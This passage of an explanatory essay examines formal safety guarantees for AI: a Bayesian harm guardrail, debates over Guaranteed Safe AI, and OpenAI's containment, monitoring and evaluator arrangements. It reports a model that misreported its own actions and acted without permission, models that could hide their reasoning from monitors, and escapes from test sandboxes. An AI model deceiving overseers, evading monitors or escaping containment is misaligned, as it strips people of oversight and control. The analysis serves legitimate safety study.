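In the example, the true theory started with a weight of 0.25. For δ = 0.01, α must therefore be below 0.0025, so α = 0.002 is small enough but 0.05 isn't.

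The proof follows the weight w of the true theory. Since the true theory generates the data, 1/w doesn't increase on average, and the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, w never falls below δ times its initial value, and this bound is more than α. Since the weights of all the theories sum to 1, the true theory then always stays in the credible set.

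This result doesn't require the environment to be an MDP or the agent to explore anything dangerous, and it allows the data to depend on the agent's earlier actions. Bengio and colleagues also prove a version for independent observations from a fixed distribution. In that version, the agent's beliefs almost surely converge on the true theory, and a single cautious theory eventually gives a valid bound, but the theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes.

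The main assumption is that the true theory starts with a positive weight. The designer doesn't know which theory is true, so α has to be small enough for any of them. With 1,024 equally weighted theories and δ = 0.01, α must be below 0.00001. If the true theory isn't on the list, its initial weight is zero and no value of α is small enough. The agent may then settle on a theory that predicts ordinary data well but fails to predict a rare disaster.

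The bound also applies to each action separately. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of harm, have about a 93% chance of causing harm at least once.

They tested the idea in a simulated bandit with ten arms. The agent had to learn which of ten features carried a reward, so it had 1,024 theories. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode, which made the most rewarding arms dangerous. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the agent died often. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that used the weighted average.

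In this experiment, the theorem covers only values of α below about 0.001, because each theory started with a weight of 1/1,024. The experiment therefore shows that the guarantee can greatly reduce the agent's reward. The agent earned more at moderate values of α, but the guarantee doesn't apply to those values, and they didn't clearly improve on the average.

The theory of harm can also be wrong in a way that data can't reveal. Suppose one theory defines harm as the robot falling, and another defines it as a sensor recording a fall. As long as the sensor works, both theories predict the same data. The cost model in InferenceGuard raised a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, both theories probably stay in the credible set until the sensor first fails. If the true theory treats tampering with the sensor as harmful, the agent can then avoid even the first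 instance.

Several problems must be solved before this theorem can be turned into a working guardrail. Nobody can compute exact Bayesian beliefs about a complicated world, so Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate them. The estimates will contain errors, and an agent that searches for high-reward actions may find the ones whose risk is underestimated. Bengio and colleagues also don't know how to limit excessive caution, although they suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour.

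### What critics doubt and what supporters reply

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI object mainly to the world model. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the proof covered only errors in the program, not the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. The critics know of no engineered system with a proof about its behaviour in the physical world, and expect at best rough estimates over short periods.

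Supporters accept that every guarantee is about a model, but reply that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model may specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can find limits that are both true and narrow enough to be useful. This seems achievable for a machine in a controlled building, but the critics' best examples come from biology, human behaviour and computer networks.

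Critics argue that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Supporters reply that it may be enough to answer a narrower question, such as whether a virus can enter human cells at all. They concede that a cautious test of this kind is beyond current capabilities. It would also reject some useful gene therapies and miss sequences that cause harm in other ways.

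Other supporters would let a biosafety board list the permitted sequences, and would prove only that the machine makes no others. This is much more plausible because the proof no longer involves the human body. However, it relies on the board to judge whether the listed sequences are safe.

Critics point out that even a true statement from a chatbot can mislead when repeated out of context, and they ask how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as nondeterministic, which works for people walking down a corridor because their speed is limited. People's responses to a message have no comparable limit, and if the model allows every possible response, the verifier can't approve any message. At least one prominent supporter concedes that guaranteed safe AI doesn't suit chatbots and recommends it for electricity grids, supply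 chains and similar systems.

An agent with internet access deals with computers whose software and owners nobody has modelled, and some of those owners may be hostile. Supporters point out that formal methods have already produced an operating-system kernel that is proven correct, and they expect AI to make such proofs much easier to produce. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. They propose extending the proofs to chips and sensors that reveal tampering. This could protect a power station's own computers, but there would still be no model of the other computers an agent deals with over the internet.

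Even with a perfect set of physical laws, prediction requires data about the present state of the world. To show how much data this can involve, critics cite a project that mapped about one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, since that also depends on facts about human cells. Supporters reply that only exact predictions require complete data, and that a cautious model can use ranges of possible values. This answers the objection about quantity, but the guarantee still fails if the real value lies outside the range or a sensor reports it wrongly.

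Supporters also expect AI systems to help write the world models and proofs. This should help more with proofs than with models, because a short program can check a proof however it was produced, but no such program can check whether a model matches the world. Critics add that AI may become good enough at modelling only after the dangerous systems exist.

A runtime monitor can check the assumptions on which a proof depends, so some critics seem to overstate their case when they call monitoring an admission that there is no real guarantee. Supporters describe a design in which a monitored agent may act only while a simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety, much as SageDynX always kept a safe way back. The verifier then needs to check only a couple of steps ahead.

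Dalrymple and colleagues' most general reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes its assumptions explicit. Outsiders can then challenge them, which is an advantage over an unexplained judgement that a system is safe, but stating the assumptions doesn't make them more likely to be true.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on the approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. Part of the programme pays researchers to develop a modelling language that can express both probabilities and nondeterminism. In early 2025, supporters agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet and said that the funded projects should serve as tests. A modelling language would make assumptions easier to write down and audit, but the critics mainly doubt that anyone can use one to write a sufficiently accurate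 model of a complicated system.

### What frontier developers promise

Frontier developers have begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments like those Waymo prepares before a software release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have historically used such cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case can include a theorem, but it can also rest entirely on tests and expert judgement.

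OpenAI has long preferred evidence from real-world use. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes learning from gradual deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". On 29 September 2026, the company published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" in the guidelines and acknowledges that it is hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI says this is because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

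The guidelines cover three areas:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks, and should track whether it recognises that it is being tested.
- **Containment.** They should strengthen the sandboxes, or isolated environments, in which models train, and use models from the training run to look for gaps.
- **Monitoring.** They should keep records that nobody can alter and run a live monitor that can pause training automatically.

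The monitor may read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes while working on a problem. OpenAI advises against showing this text to the programs that grade the model, because training could then teach the model to hide its intentions. This advice applies only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) covers training, internal use and public release. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. It relies more on containment during training, when a model's behavior is less certain, and more on alignment and other controls as the model gains access to the outside world.

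The argument here is that several layers of protection are unlikely to fail together, which is not a theorem about harm. As with a car's two sensing systems, it depends on the layers failing largely independently, but a model that can get past a sandbox may also be better at avoiding a monitor.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that test environments they had assumed to be isolated were not, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. A world model for those tests would probably have included the assumption that nothing inside them could affect anything outside. A verifier could have produced a valid proof from that model, but the proof would have given no protection because the assumption was false.

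The disclosures also affect the methods that learn from mistakes. The barrier learner and many of the shields depend on a simulator where errors do no harm, but a test environment provides this only if it is isolated. Isolation is harder to justify as an assumption about a capable agent than an assumption about a slippery floor, because the agent can search for actions that the designer failed to consider. OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone, and now has its strongest models continually try to break out of its training environments. Such tests can find gaps, but a failed escape attempt doesn't prove that a more capable model would fail too.

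### What the tests have caught and missed

Internal tests led OpenAI to withhold a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. In August 2026, OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it studied smaller ones.

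Other failures appeared only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that behaved in unwanted ways when employees tried it out. Existing evaluations hadn't captured this behavior. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. Somebody has to encounter each new kind of failure first, as with an agent that can learn about a trap only by entering it.

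Smaller training runs may not reveal everything either. In an essay published by OpenAI, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that more capable models work in situations increasingly unlike their training, and that it can be hard to be sure how they will act. The rule of three therefore doesn't apply to the results of such tests.

Outside assessors are now examining some of OpenAI's evidence. On 16 November 2026, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Their first assessments are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases. Apollo Research plans to place a team of six inside the company for four months to assess four claims:

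1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not lead models to attempt subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are much easier to investigate than a general claim that a model is safe, and each could turn out to be false. But even together, they don't bound the probability of harm. The first three could all be true of a model that later behaves differently in a new situation, and the fourth depends on the model continuing to reveal its reasoning.

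The assessors' access is also limited to some internal models, data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. thezvi argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how removals affect its conclusions, and will list the questions it couldn't assess.
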